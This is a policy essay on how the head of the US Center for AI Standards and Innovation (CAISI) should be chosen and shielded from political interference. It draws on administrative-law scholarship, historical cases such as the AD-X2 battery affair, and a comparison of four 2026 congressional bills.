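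Values also affect what an institute measures. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models reflected Communist Party talking points and censorship, as Khanna noted in his letter to Lutnick. Another government might have preferred to test whether American models discriminate against job applicants. Expertise in testing is not enough to decide which is the better use of a small staff.

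By July 2026, CyberScoop reported, the White House had made CAISI's work one of the main ways to decide which new models represented a step change in cyber or other capabilities. If CAISI's findings can influence export controls or national security policy, supporters of political control have a stronger reason to want an elected official to answer for them.

Supporters of control by the elected government can also argue from CAISI's origin. A central bank head who resists a president can usually cite a statute that sets out the bank's purpose. The CAISI director has no such statute, because the executive created the centre and set its present duties. If she defied the president, she would have little to appeal to except her own judgement. The lack of a statute shows that Congress has not told her to do something different from what the president wants, but it does not show that he will use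 his control well. The argument would also no longer hold if Congress gave the centre duties in law.

Kagan's own exceptions are harder for supporters to deal with. She thought presidents should leave purely scientific determinations alone but have a strong role where the science is uncertain and public interests compete. She also opposed presidential direction of prosecutions, because cases about particular people and companies give the most room for favours and vendettas. CAISI does not prosecute anyone, but it tests particular companies' products, and in 2026 the administration was fighting one of those companies in court.

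On Kagan's reasoning, a president could properly tell the centre to put cyber risks first, but should not tell it to find that a particular company's model had failed. This distinction is hard to enforce in practice because the president can dismiss a director for refusing either order. A director who knows what result the president wants may also produce it without being ordered to.

### Control without stated reasons

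The accountability argument works only if voters can find out who decided what. Kagan contrasted Ronald Reagan, who usually kept his staff's influence over regulation confidential, with Clinton, who issued public directives and presented agencies' decisions as his own. She thought hidden control left a president freer to serve narrow interests. Charles Fried, who had helped the Reagan administration try to establish a unitary executive, also wanted lines of responsibility to be "stark and clear".

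Much of the administration's control over CAISI in 2026 failed this test. The Commerce Department did not say publicly what the objections to Burns were. In August, Khanna asked Lutnick for the "specific justifications" for both directors' departures and for the decision to block the centre's reports, and gave him until 1 September to reply. In November, the White House did not respond to specific questions from the Associated Press about the centre.

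The same problem affects the centre's research. Khanna wrote that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on content manipulation in its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan directed it to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". The White House may have changed its mind, or the centre may have had other priorities. A voter who cared about Chinese propaganda could not tell whether to blame Trump, Lutnick or the centre's own managers.

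A defender of political control could reply that voters don't need these details, because whoever pushed Burns out worked for Trump, so Trump is responsible. Kagan made a related point. She admitted that by "the President" she often meant the president and his closest advisers, but argued that everyone who competes with him for control of agencies relies on staff too.

This is a good reason to hold Trump responsible for leaving the centre without a permanent director, which anyone can see. It is less help in judging Burns's removal, because voters would need to know the reason for it. The removal might have been a sensible precaution if the reason was a conflict of interest, but it was an abuse if the aim was to punish Anthropic.

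Even open political control may not be enough to make an agency's decisions legitimate. Bressman, in the *New York University Law Review*, argues that accountability cannot do this by itself, and she treats arbitrariness as a separate problem. A president can announce a decision and take the blame for it without having a good reason. Amos Toh, the Brennan Center lawyer, told the Associated Press that decisions about AI safety testing "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

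Governments have some excuse for saying little about people they dismiss, since a public explanation can be unfair to them. But they could still publish the general rule they applied, such as a limit on hiring directors from AI companies.

### Directors who come from AI companies

Someone who wants the director to be independent of politicians might still want to keep a recent Anthropic employee out of the job. A director may own shares in her former employer, hope to return to it, or think well of her old colleagues. She may also be too harsh on the company because she left on bad terms or wants to prove her independence. Even if she is fair, a rival company may suspect otherwise and stop sending the institute its models.

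This kind of suspicion was easy to find in 2026. In July, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that a push to restrict Chinese models would mainly serve companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. He called them a "duopoly" that was trying to eliminate open-source competition, according to SAN. CAISI tests those Chinese models, and if Burns had been in charge when it reported on Kimi K3's safeguards, people who agreed with Sacks would have had reason to distrust the finding.

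Governments usually deal with conflicts of interest through recusal, divestment and cooling-off periods. Recusal means that someone else makes the decisions about a company an official has ties to. Divestment means that she sells her shares. A cooling-off period makes her wait before taking a post or handling her former employer's business. It can also make her wait, after leaving government, before working for a company she dealt with or lobbying her old agency.

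Federal law includes versions of all these rules. A criminal statute generally bars officials from taking part in particular matters that affect their own financial interests, or those of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. Officials who have to sell assets can apply for a certificate that lets them defer capital gains tax. Under ethics rules, an official must also stay out of matters involving anyone who employed her in the past year if a reasonable person would question her impartiality, unless her agency authorises her to take part.

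### Whether ethics rules are enough

Divestment deals well with a director's financial interests, but it would not change what she thinks of her former colleagues. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell quickly. Until a director sold her Anthropic shares, she might have to avoid tests of OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, because a rival's failure could make her shares more valuable.

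Assuming that Burns left Anthropic in April 2026, the one-year rule would ordinarily have kept him out of matters involving the company until April 2027. He could still have dealt with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and probably with OpenAI, since he had left it for Anthropic in December 2024. But he would have missed the June dispute over Anthropic's models, one of the most important of the year. A deputy could have taken over, but would have been handling a case involving their boss's former employer.

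Recusal works less well for general decisions. When a director decides how demanding a test for biological risk should be, the decision affects every developer. A rule recusing her from matters involving Anthropic might not cover that decision, even if it favoured Anthropic's methods. Recusal from Anthropic's tests also would not have answered a complaint like Sacks's, because Kimi K3 is another company's model.

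A long wait before appointment would deal with more of the problem, but the government would lose more expertise. A two-year rule would have kept Burns out until April 2028, when much of his knowledge of the newest models would have been out of date. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and much of the expertise in how those models fail is inside those companies. Academics and nonprofit evaluators know a good deal too, but some depend on the same companies for access or money.

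The director may not need to be the one with technical knowledge. CAISI's researchers kept testing models under Fall, an administrator. The Biden administration had likewise paired Kelly, who came from the White House, with Christiano, who had led a safety research team at OpenAI until 2021. A conflict of interest is easier to manage in a subordinate, because a director without one can have someone else check the work. But an administrator may not notice when a company, or her own technical staff, has misled her.

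A government can therefore reasonably exclude recent employees of the tested companies from the director's post, at least while other capable candidates are available. But a government worried about favouritism would turn away someone from OpenAI or xAI as readily as someone from Anthropic, and it would announce the rule before choosing anybody. The reported objection to Burns concerned one company, and the Commerce Department cited no such rule when it replaced him.

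## The case for shielding the head from politics

A rule against hiring directors from AI companies would narrow a government's choice, but the government could still dismiss a director the day after appointing her. Many people who want to protect agency heads from dismissal, including some who don't trust experts more than voters, think governments themselves lose something when they can replace an official at any moment.

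### Why a government might tie its own hands

Suppose a government wants a company to build a power station. Once the station is built, the company can't move it, and politicians can win votes by forcing the price of electricity below cost. A company that expects this will build less than the country needs, or nothing. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, used this problem to help explain why European governments had handed so much power to independent regulators. Ministers can promise to keep prices fair, but they may lose the next election, and one parliament cannot bind the next. A company has more reason to invest if prices are set by someone whose job does not depend on ministers.

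Majone gives an older American example. City governments regulated most utilities in the nineteenth century, but between 1907 and 1922 nearly thirty states set up commissions to do it instead. Some economic historians think the states wanted to stop cities from imposing rules that would scare off investors.

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency. A policy that was best when a government announced it may no longer be best once people have acted on it. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, traces the idea to a 1977 article by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Even a government that adapts its policy to new circumstances for the public good can defeat its own aims, because people who expect the change will act on that expectation.

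A company that gives an AI institute an unreleased model is in a similar position to the builder of the power station. It cannot take back what the testers have learned, and the government may later use that knowledge in ways nobody intended. Officials might reveal a weakness during a contract dispute, or keep quiet about one in a rival's model. A company that expects this will send its models late, or stop sending them. The government then learns less about the models it most needs to understand, so even a president who likes being able to dismiss the director could gain by giving up some of that power.

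The comparison with utilities is imperfect, though, because a power station is stuck in one place for decades, while an AI company risks one model at a time and can refuse to hand over the next. The possibility of refusal already gives the government a reason to behave well. Protecting the director also constrains only the director's office. The Commerce Department could have put export controls on Anthropic's models no matter how secure Chris Fall's job had been. A rule limiting what the government may do with test results, like the one in the draft House bill, seems a more direct remedy for this fear.

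Gilardi tested whether governments delegate for the reasons Majone gave. He scored the formal independence of 33 regulators in seven European countries from 0 to 1. Economic regulators, such as those for electricity and telecommunications, scored higher than regulators of food and medicines. Britain's telecommunications regulator scored 0.74 and its Food Standards Agency 0.41. This fits the idea that governments delegate to reassure investors. But Majone had expected credibility to matter as much in social regulation, such as health and safety, and Gilardi did not find that it did. He also found no sign that countries more exposed to international trade and investment delegated more.

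An AI institute tests for dangers to the public, so Gilardi's results suggest that governments will feel less pressure to protect its head than to protect an electricity regulator. The results don't show that protection would be useless. Britain's medicines regulator, which judged companies' products before sale as an AI institute does, scored 0.70.

Governments also delegate for a less public-spirited reason. Gilardi (2005) argues that a government afraid of losing office may use an independent agency to stop its successors from changing its policies, and his data on seventeen countries are consistent with this. If the Trump administration, in its final months, gave a director a protected six-year term, companies might find the institute more predictable, but voters who had just chosen a different president would have good reason to object.

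### Learning a job that may not last

Job security can also affect how much officials bother to learn. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) presents a mathematical model of this choice, with a legislature and an official over two periods. Some officials, the "zealots", care about what policy achieves, while the "slackers" care only about pay.

In each period, the legislature decides how much discretion the official has to depart from its standard policy. She can put effort into becoming an expert, which lets her see the circumstances that will affect the outcome and adjust policy to them. After the first period, she can leave for a better-paid job or try to keep her post, which she may still lose.

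A slacker never becomes an expert, because she is going to leave for the higher salary anyway and the knowledge is worth little elsewhere. A zealot's choice is harder. With the terms of the published condition rearranged, she learns if

a + p(b − d) > c

Here *c* is the cost of learning, *a* is what the knowledge is worth to her in the first period, and *p* is the chance that she can keep her post. If she keeps it, she gains *b*, the value to her of making policy as an expert instead of leaving it to a replacement, and gives up *d*, the extra pay she could have earned outside.

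Suppose *c* is 10, *a* is 6, *b* is 9 and *d* is 3. An official with an 80 per cent chance of keeping her post learns, because 6 + 0.8 × 6 is 10.8, which is more than *c*. With a 50 per cent chance, the total is 9, so she does not learn. Gailmard and Patty assume that *a* is smaller than *c*, so an official who is certain to lose her post never finds learning worthwhile.

Job security alone is not enough to make an expert learn. The extra discretion the legislature gives her in the second period is a large part of *b*. If she expected none and *b* fell to 3, she would gain nothing by staying, so even a guaranteed job would not persuade her to learn. Moving a director's responsibilities to the White House could therefore discourage learning as much as threatening to dismiss her.

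The legislature has its own reason to allow discretion. Suppose it wants an outcome of 0, the official wants 2, and events will push the outcome up or down by 5. An official who doesn't know which way events will push can only apply the standard policy, and the outcome misses the legislature's target by 5. An expert with discretion can correct for events and get 2 every time, which the legislature prefers to a miss of 5. If the official wanted 8, discretion would lead to a miss of 8, so the legislature would restrict her and she would have less reason to gain expertise.

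Gailmard and Patty conclude that a government can have either "politicized competence" or no competence. In their model, the experts who stay are people with strong views about policy, so there are no neutral experts except in the unlikely case where an official wants exactly what the legislature wants. Officials don't develop expertise when tenure is very insecure, when their aims are too far from the legislature's, when expertise is too hard to acquire, or when government pay is too low. Expertise also disappears if nearly every potential official is a zealot, because each can take a better-paid job elsewhere and trust that her replacement will do the work.

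This is a problem for the argument that a director should be shielded because she is neutral. If this model is right, an institute's best-informed testers will probably be people who care a great deal about AI risk or about American technology, and job security helps to keep them. But a legislature would still benefit from experts on AI testing, even opinionated ones, because it is so hard to know beforehand what a new AI system can do.

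The model fits an AI institute only in part, because it concerns knowledge worth more inside government than outside, such as how to run a classified test or get two agencies to share results. AI companies pay well for general skill in testing AI models, so people will acquire that skill without a secure government job. The same salaries make it harder for an institute to keep them. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) studied how wages and promotion rules can help when politicians cannot make a binding promise not to meddle, and found that the right rules depend heavily on whether an agency's expertise sells in the private sector.

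A government could also avoid the problem by choosing a director who is already an expert. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* describes the appointment of an expert named Uhler to run the Steamboat Inspection Service. Politicians were filling the Post Office with thousands of loyalists at the time, but they took it for granted that an expert should run the steamboat service. The example shows that a political system can find a good head without shielding every post, though Uhler might have learned less, or said less, if he had expected to lose his job within months.

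### Whether anyone believes the results

An institute's findings are useful only if people believe them. People learn little from a result if they think it depends on which AI company the president currently favors.

Suppose an institute tests 200 models, of which 100 are safe. An honest tester passes all the safe models and mistakenly passes 10 of the dangerous ones, so about 91 per cent of the models she passes are safe. If political pressure makes her pass 50 of the dangerous ones, the figure falls to about 67 per cent. Nobody outside the institute can tell which passes came from pressure, so people will trust all of them less. Political control can therefore hurt even a company the president favours, because the passes it earned honestly become less credible.

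The quarrel with Anthropic in 2026 made this problem hard to avoid. Outsiders could have seen a bad result for the company as punishment, or a good one as part of a settlement. CAISI had also paused its public reports, so outsiders knew of its favourable view of Anthropic's safeguards mainly from Anthropic. In November, the Associated Press (AP) reported that critics of CAISI's new ties to the White House feared that somebody would alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. The AP did not report that anyone had done so, but people may stop relying on the findings even if the fear is mistaken.

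Something like this seems to have happened in American public health. CSIS's *CDC Director’s Nomination Is an Opportunity to Reconstitute the CDC* reports that a clear majority of Americans question whether federal vaccine recommendations reflect the best science or a political agenda. Parents decide whether to follow a recommendation, as a hospital might decide whether to buy an AI product that an institute has tested. The parallel is loose, since vaccine advice involves judgement as well as measurement, and people distrusted it for many reasons besides who ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

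Shielding the director is only one way to make results believable. An institute can publish its methods so that others can repeat the test, though it would have to leave out details that help attackers. Two governments can also test the same model, as CAISI and the British institute did with Kimi K3. If their results agree, one president's preferences are unlikely to explain them. These checks protect the findings whoever is in charge, but a director who fears for her job may still choose not to run an awkward test.

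### Ways of protecting a head

The most familiar protection is a fixed term that runs past the next election, which guards against automatic replacement when a new president arrives. If Elizabeth Kelly had started a six-year term in February 2024, she would have been in office until February 2030, a year after Trump's second term ends. An elected government might resent having to keep its predecessor's choice for that long. A fixed term achieves little if the president can end it at will, so it needs removal protection, a rule that the president may dismiss the head only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. Making the term non-renewable removes the temptation to please whoever would decide on reappointment.

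Gilardi's index scores the rules on an agency head's term, dismissal and appointment. A term of more than eight years gets the top score, and having no fixed term gets zero. Heads also score higher if they are protected from dismissal over policy, or if someone other than one or two ministers appoints them. CAISI's director would score close to zero, because the Commerce Secretary appoints the director, has announced no fixed term, and faces no known statutory limit on dismissing the director.

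A merit panel ranks candidates for director on published criteria, and the minister must choose from its shortlist or explain why not. This guards against the appointment of political loyalists and friends of a particular company. It might also have prevented Collin Burns's appointment, which lasted four days, since a panel would have had to discuss his work at Anthropic before anyone offered him the post. A panel would not protect a director after she started, and a minister who picks its members can influence the shortlist.

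If a board runs an institute, a president cannot change the institute's direction by replacing one person. If five members serve five-year terms and one seat falls vacant each year, a new president who cannot dismiss members has to wait until his third year to appoint a majority. A board also limits the influence of a single zealous or biased director. But a board may be slow, and an institute sometimes has only days to test a model before release.

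Legislative confirmation guards against nominees whom only the president's own circle could accept, but how well it does so depends on the legislature. MeriTalk's *Senate Confirms Jay Clayton as Director of National Intelligence* reports that in July 2026 the Senate approved Clayton, who later took charge of the Super Intelligence Force, by 51 votes to 47, strictly on party lines. Such a vote shows little more than that the president's party accepts the nominee.

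A government can also put the institute outside the ministry, with its own budget and staff, which makes it harder for a minister to edit its reports or reassign its testers. Ministers can still apply pressure. Majone describes Britain's National Rivers Authority, a water-pollution regulator separate from the environment department. Its first director general resigned, allegedly because a minister in that department had pressed him to be lenient with a textile firm near the minister's constituency.

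In 2026, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, told the Associated Press that she hoped "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would make policy, because institutions this powerful "can drastically improve our lives, or the alternative". A merit panel comes closest to what she described, though a board with members from both parties could also work. Demis Hassabis's proposal for an independent, industry-led body would move oversight out of the ministry altogether. Making CAISI a permanent unit of NIST, as Jay Obernolte has called for, would protect the centre, though not necessarily its director.

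Formal protection seems to make some difference. Koop found that formal independence helped to predict how independent Western European regulators were in practice, though the rule of law and the number of political actors able to block a change also mattered.

### Capture by companies or by experts

An institute that does not answer to the president may come to answer to AI companies or to its own experts instead. The companies supply its models and might later hire its staff. The experts may decide how much risk the public should bear and treat any disagreement as ignorance. Voigt notes in *Non-Majoritarian Institutions* that critics accuse independent bodies in general of promoting technocracy at democracy's expense, and that some political scientists blame them for strengthening populists.

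Political control of the post does not remove the real danger from companies, because they can also go to presidents and cabinet secretaries, as Amazon's chief executive did in June 2026. To influence a protected director, a company has to persuade her or offer her something, and ethics rules can make such offers difficult. How the institute is funded matters more. Fees from the companies it tests would protect it from budget cuts by a hostile president, but would make it depend on those companies for money as well as models.

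The danger from experts is harder to deal with, since in Gailmard and Patty's model the people who stay have strong views. Majone's solution was to make independent officials explain their decisions. If a director has to publish her reasons, other experts can criticise her reasoning, and courts can review decisions that have legal force. He also thought that an independent body should have a narrow task. For an AI institute, that would mean measuring risks and leaving elected officials to decide whether to accept them.

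Majone accepted that elected politicians must sometimes overrule an independent agency, and thought this should be "neither too easy nor too difficult". He described how Germany handled mergers. If the Cartel Office blocked one, the companies could ask the economics minister to allow it, but the minister first had to get the opinion of the Monopoly Commission, another independent body. Ministers rarely interfered, and everyone could see when they did.

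The same idea could answer much of the accountability argument for political control. A Commerce Secretary could keep the power to stop CAISI from publishing a report, but only by signing a public order that gave reasons. Had this rule been in force in June 2026, when officials told CAISI to pause its reports, voters would have known whom to blame. The Secretary could still withhold dangerous details while admitting that he was doing so. Such a rule would leave the government in control and make that control visible, which Kagan also wanted.

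Even well-designed protections cannot bind a determined government forever. Majone pointed out that the independence of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, rested on a law that any parliamentary majority could change. In 1990 Helmut Kohl imposed immediate monetary union with East Germany even though the bank's president publicly opposed it. Protections can still make interference slower and more embarrassing, which may be enough to deter a minister who is merely annoyed by a test result.

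### Confirmation and empty posts

Requiring a legislature to confirm an agency's head can leave the post empty for a long time. Sean Plankey's first nomination to run CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, expired at the end of 2025 after months of inaction, according to SC Media's *Note to US Senate*, a commentary in his favour. On 19 November 2026 a Senate committee was still questioning a prospective head of the agency, according to News From The States' *US Senate panel grills Trump cyber director about outages making people ‘jittery’* (2026).

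A president can fill a vacancy with an acting head the Senate has not approved. Bill Pulte, a housing executive with no national security experience, ran the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for 40 days before Clayton arrived. Lillis, Holmes and colleagues (2026) report in *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil* that Pulte did not use secret intelligence against the president's enemies, which had been his critics' worst fear. Several senators said this fear had encouraged them to confirm Clayton quickly. Alarm about an acting head can therefore shorten a vacancy, but an appointment system should not rely on it.

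The objection is a strong one against requiring Senate confirmation for CAISI's director, especially now that a Democratic Senate is about to face a Republican president, but it is weaker against shielding her from politics in general. CAISI has gone without a permanent director for long periods even though the Senate has no say in the appointment, and a fixed term, a merit panel or removal protection would not need a Senate vote either.

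If Congress did want a vote, it could let the outgoing director stay until her successor took office. That would help when a term ended but not when a director resigned, so the law could also make a senior career official the acting head automatically after a resignation. The president would then gain less by leaving the post empty, since he could not choose the acting head himself.

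## The case that agreement on the mandate protects the head best

Fixed terms, merit panels and rules about acting heads protect a director from people who want to remove her. The third view is that she is safer when the people with the power to remove her want the agency's work done. They then gain little by replacing her, because a successor would do much the same things. If they don't want the work done, they can usually get round an appointment rule by cutting her budget, reassigning her staff or making the job unpleasant until she resigns.

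Testing this view requires evidence of agreement other than the head's survival, such as votes, budgets, or what ministers said about the agency before the quarrel began. Otherwise, any dismissal can be explained afterwards by saying that agreement must have been missing. It also matters whether those who agree have the power to dismiss the head, since a legislature without that power may admire her work without making her any safer.

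### How opponents help to design an agency

In his 1989 chapter "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure", the political scientist Terry Moe argued that nobody designs American agencies to be effective. The winners of a fight in Congress may lose the next election, so they protect a new agency from their successors by writing its duties and procedures into law in great detail. This leaves the agency's experts little room for judgement. The winners also rarely have enough votes to act alone, so they have to bargain with the agency's opponents, who ask for things that will weaken it, such as divided authority, slow procedures and many chances to appeal.

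One of Moe's examples is the workplace safety law of 1970. Trade unions wanted the Labor Department, where they had allies, to control the whole programme, while business groups wanted the department to control as little of it as possible. Under the compromise, the department set standards and inspected workplaces, but a separate commission heard employers' appeals and a research institute in the health department studied the hazards.

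Another example is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress created in 1972. Its members had seven-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the law also required the commission to invite outsiders, including the affected industries, to draft its safety standards. It issued few standards in its early years. In 1981 the Reagan administration, some of whose officials wanted to abolish the commission, cut its budget heavily. The members' strong legal protection did not secure the administration's support for the commission's work.

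Moe argues that people ask for legal protection when they expect enemies. This makes it hard to compare protected and unprotected heads, because the best-protected heads may work at the most disputed agencies. If they leave early, the dispute may be the reason, and the protection may still have helped.

A bill to write CAISI into law would need votes from members of Congress who think the centre should do less, or who want another body to do its work, and each of them could ask for something in return.

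### Reputation as protection

Daniel Carpenter gave a more hopeful account in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of American federal departments from 1862 to 1928. He argued that some officials persuaded politicians to accept programmes they had not asked for by building a strong reputation. Officials at the Post Office and the Agriculture Department convinced several different groups, such as farmers, women's clubs, scientists and newspapers, that they could do useful work that nobody else could. A politician who attacked them would have had to take on all those groups at once. The Interior Department never built such a reputation, and politicians gave it much less freedom.

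Reputation seems to protect an agency better than it protects its head. Gifford Pinchot made the Forest Service famous, but President Taft dismissed him in January 1910 after he publicly attacked the Interior Secretary. Taft replaced him with Henry Graves, an old colleague of Pinchot's who shared his aims, and the Forest Service went on much as before. Someone who thinks agreement on the mandate protects the head best could fairly say that Taft objected to Pinchot's insubordination, not to forestry. But then agreement on the mandate doesn't protect a head from dismissal for any other reason.

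CAISI would find it hard to build a reputation the way those agencies did. Farmers could see whether their mail arrived, but the public sees nothing when a testing office finds a dangerous fault and the company quietly repairs it. Much of the work on weapons also has to stay secret. The administration made this worse when it paused the centre's reports in June 2026, since outsiders need to see the centre's results to come to value them.

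### The battery additive AD-X2

A case from NIST's history tests both arguments. In 1953 NIST was called the National Bureau of Standards, and its director was Allen Astin, a physicist whom President Truman had appointed. The president could dismiss him at will.

The trouble began with AD-X2, a powder that a California businessman, Jess Ritchie, sold to revive worn-out car batteries. It consisted mainly of sodium sulphate and magnesium sulphate (Epsom salts). The bureau had tested battery additives for decades without finding one that worked. At the request of other parts of the government, its staff compared batteries treated with AD-X2 to similar untreated ones and found no useful difference.

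Ritchie had many satisfied customers, perhaps because his instructions told them to recharge the battery slowly, which can help a battery even without an additive. He complained to members of Congress, and many senators wrote to the bureau on his behalf. A Senate committee had the powder tested at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where a chemical engineer reported some effects under laboratory conditions. Ritchie's supporters took this as proof that the bureau was wrong.

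In February 1953 the Post Office issued a fraud order that stopped Ritchie's company from doing business by mail. Sinclair Weeks, the new Republican Commerce Secretary, got the order suspended within days. In late March his assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, asked Astin to resign, and Astin did. Weeks told senators that he was no scientist but that the bureau had not been objective enough, because it ignored "the play of the market place".

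The reaction surprised the administration. Scientific societies protested, newspapers took up the story, and several hundred of the bureau's staff reportedly threatened to leave. In April Weeks let Astin stay temporarily while outside committees, set up with help from the National Academy of Sciences, investigated. In August he let Astin stay permanently. The academy's committee on AD-X2 reported in the autumn that the bureau's work was sound and the powder had no merit. Astin ran the bureau until 1969.

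Weeks kept Astin before the academy had reached its verdict, so Astin can't have been saved by being proved right. More likely, losing him had become too damaging for the department. The bureau was then more than fifty years old, and manufacturers, universities and the armed forces all relied on its measurements. Even those with no interest in battery powder had reason to worry if the bureau's director could lose his job over a test result.

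The affair supports Carpenter more than it supports the simple version of the third view. Hardly anyone disputed the bureau's main work, yet Astin lost his job for a time in a dispute over a small part of it, judging a commercial product. Agreement on the mandate did not prevent the dismissal, but it gave him allies who could reverse it. They did not win everything, since in August the Post Office dropped its fraud order for good, which let Ritchie go on selling the powder by mail.

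CAISI's directors in 2026 had few of Astin's advantages. Collin Burns had no record in the post for others to defend, and Chris Fall had only a short one, at a centre less than three years old. Many of the people best able to judge the centre's work were employees of the companies it tested, whereas most of the physicists who defended Astin had no stake in the battery trade.

### The director in four bills

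A statute is one way to record agreement on a mandate. Four proposals from 2026 would write CAISI into law. The earliest is the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), which Senator Todd Young, a Republican, introduced in February with one other Republican and two Democrats. In April, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516) in the U.S. House of Representatives.

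Obernolte then worked with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. On 18 June he introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, with the Democrat Valerie Foushee and three Republicans, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. The table's details of H.R. 9363 come from the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a revised text that the committee adopted with a few additions.

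| | S. 3952 | H.R. 8516 | Great American AI Act draft | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the centre | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Who chooses the head | No clause; the NIST director sets up the centre | The NIST director serves, or names a designee | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary, through an under secretary |
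| Qualifications | None | "Appropriate" designee | None | Experience and ability to lead the work |
| Fixed term | None | None | None | None |
| Removal rule | None | None | None | None |
| Powers | Voluntary testing and guidance; no new enforcement power | Testing, research and voluntary standards | Testing; licensing of outside auditors; fees | Voluntary testing; no regulatory power |
| Funding | No sum in the section on the centre | Depends on appropriations | $100 million a year for 2027–29, plus fees | $20 million a year for 2027–32 |

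None of the four would make a director harder to dismiss. The experience requirement in H.R. 9363 would exclude very few people, and both Burns and Fall could probably have met it. H.R. 8516 would come closest to giving the Senate a say, because the Senate-confirmed NIST director could run the centre personally, as Arvind Raman has done since July. But the NIST director could also appoint someone else and, since no rule prevents it, presumably replace that person at any time.

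Some clauses would strengthen the director's post itself. Under both the Great American draft and H.R. 9363, the director would join any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Either would have given Fall a right to take part in the White House's discussions of Anthropic's models in June. H.R. 9363 would also let the director decide whether to publish an evaluation. That would make it more awkward to give an order like the June pause, though a Secretary who could dismiss the director might not need to.

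The section on the centre would also lapse after three years under the Great American draft and after five under H.R. 9363. A lapse date forces Congress to look at the centre again, which may be wise when the technology changes so fast. It also gives opponents another chance to weaken or end the centre, which Moe would expect them to want.

### A mandate narrow enough for everyone

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to none in June 2026. The vote looks like the kind of agreement that would protect an institute's head under the third view, so how the committee reached it matters.

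The Great American draft contained many of the same ideas about the centre. It would also have blocked many state laws on AI development and made the largest developers publish safety plans and undergo audits. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called the override of state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026) explained in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a single bill might have gone to as many as eight House committees.

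H.R. 9363 kept the centre but left out the disputed issue of state laws. It also narrowed the centre's purpose. H.R. 8516 repeatedly lists safety among the qualities the centre should study, while H.R. 9363 refers to risks to national and economic security. Obernolte sponsored both bills, so he did not think the two descriptions were incompatible. The narrower one may simply have been easier to pass.

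The committee kept other disagreements out of the bill too. The House Science Committee's record shows that Foushee withdrew an amendment on assessing AI's risks to children. Obernolte withdrew one to raise the centre's funding to $100 million a year. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman, supported more money but wanted to act "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Members added work on AI agents, on explaining how models reach their outputs, and on AI systems that carry out AI research, all technical subjects that don't divide the parties much.

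The unanimous vote on CAISI is also only modest evidence of deep agreement about it. The committee approved ten bills at that meeting, eight of them with no votes against. Luz Rivas, a Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull a different bill, on data centres, if she offered an amendment about the centres' effects on nearby communities. Babin replied that he encouraged debate but that members should not assume the committee would take up every amendment. A committee that works like this can produce unanimous votes on many subjects.

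The narrow text leaves some hard questions for the director. Within 180 days, she and other officials would have to define which AI systems the centre covers. She would also judge which systems affect "economic security", which could mean protecting power stations from hackers or American companies from Chinese competitors. People who voted for the same text may want different answers from her. In that case they would fight over who becomes director, the opposite of what supporters of the third view expect.

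A narrow mandate could still help. If the law required the centre to test whether AI models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, a new administration would have less reason to replace a director who did that well. She would also have less scope to annoy people by working on other subjects, such as political bias. The drawback is that the centre might not study those subjects at all, even if they were important.

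### Mandatory reviews by the National Security Agency

Other members of Congress want the government to do more than offer voluntary tests. In July, Trahan and Obernolte put the auditing rules from their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could write rules, license auditors and receive reports of serious incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Commerce Secretary would appoint this officer, although most under secretaries need Senate confirmation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the Secretary could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model.

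If Congress passed both bills, the CAISI director might become less important than the new under secretary. That could make the director's job safer, since people tend to fight over the more powerful post.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a framework for testing advanced models before release. In the House, Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill as requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems.

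Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give the testing to a different agency, the NSA. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have the Commerce Department write the rules. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to give the NSA access before releasing a powerful model or a substantially changed version of one. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to check whether the model had serious cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to act on the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

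The bill goes well beyond Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, in which he asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme and ruled out compulsory licensing. A Democrat and a Republican sponsored the bill, which is evidence against the idea that only a weak mandate can attract both parties. But two sponsors are far from a majority, and the bill had only just gone to committee.

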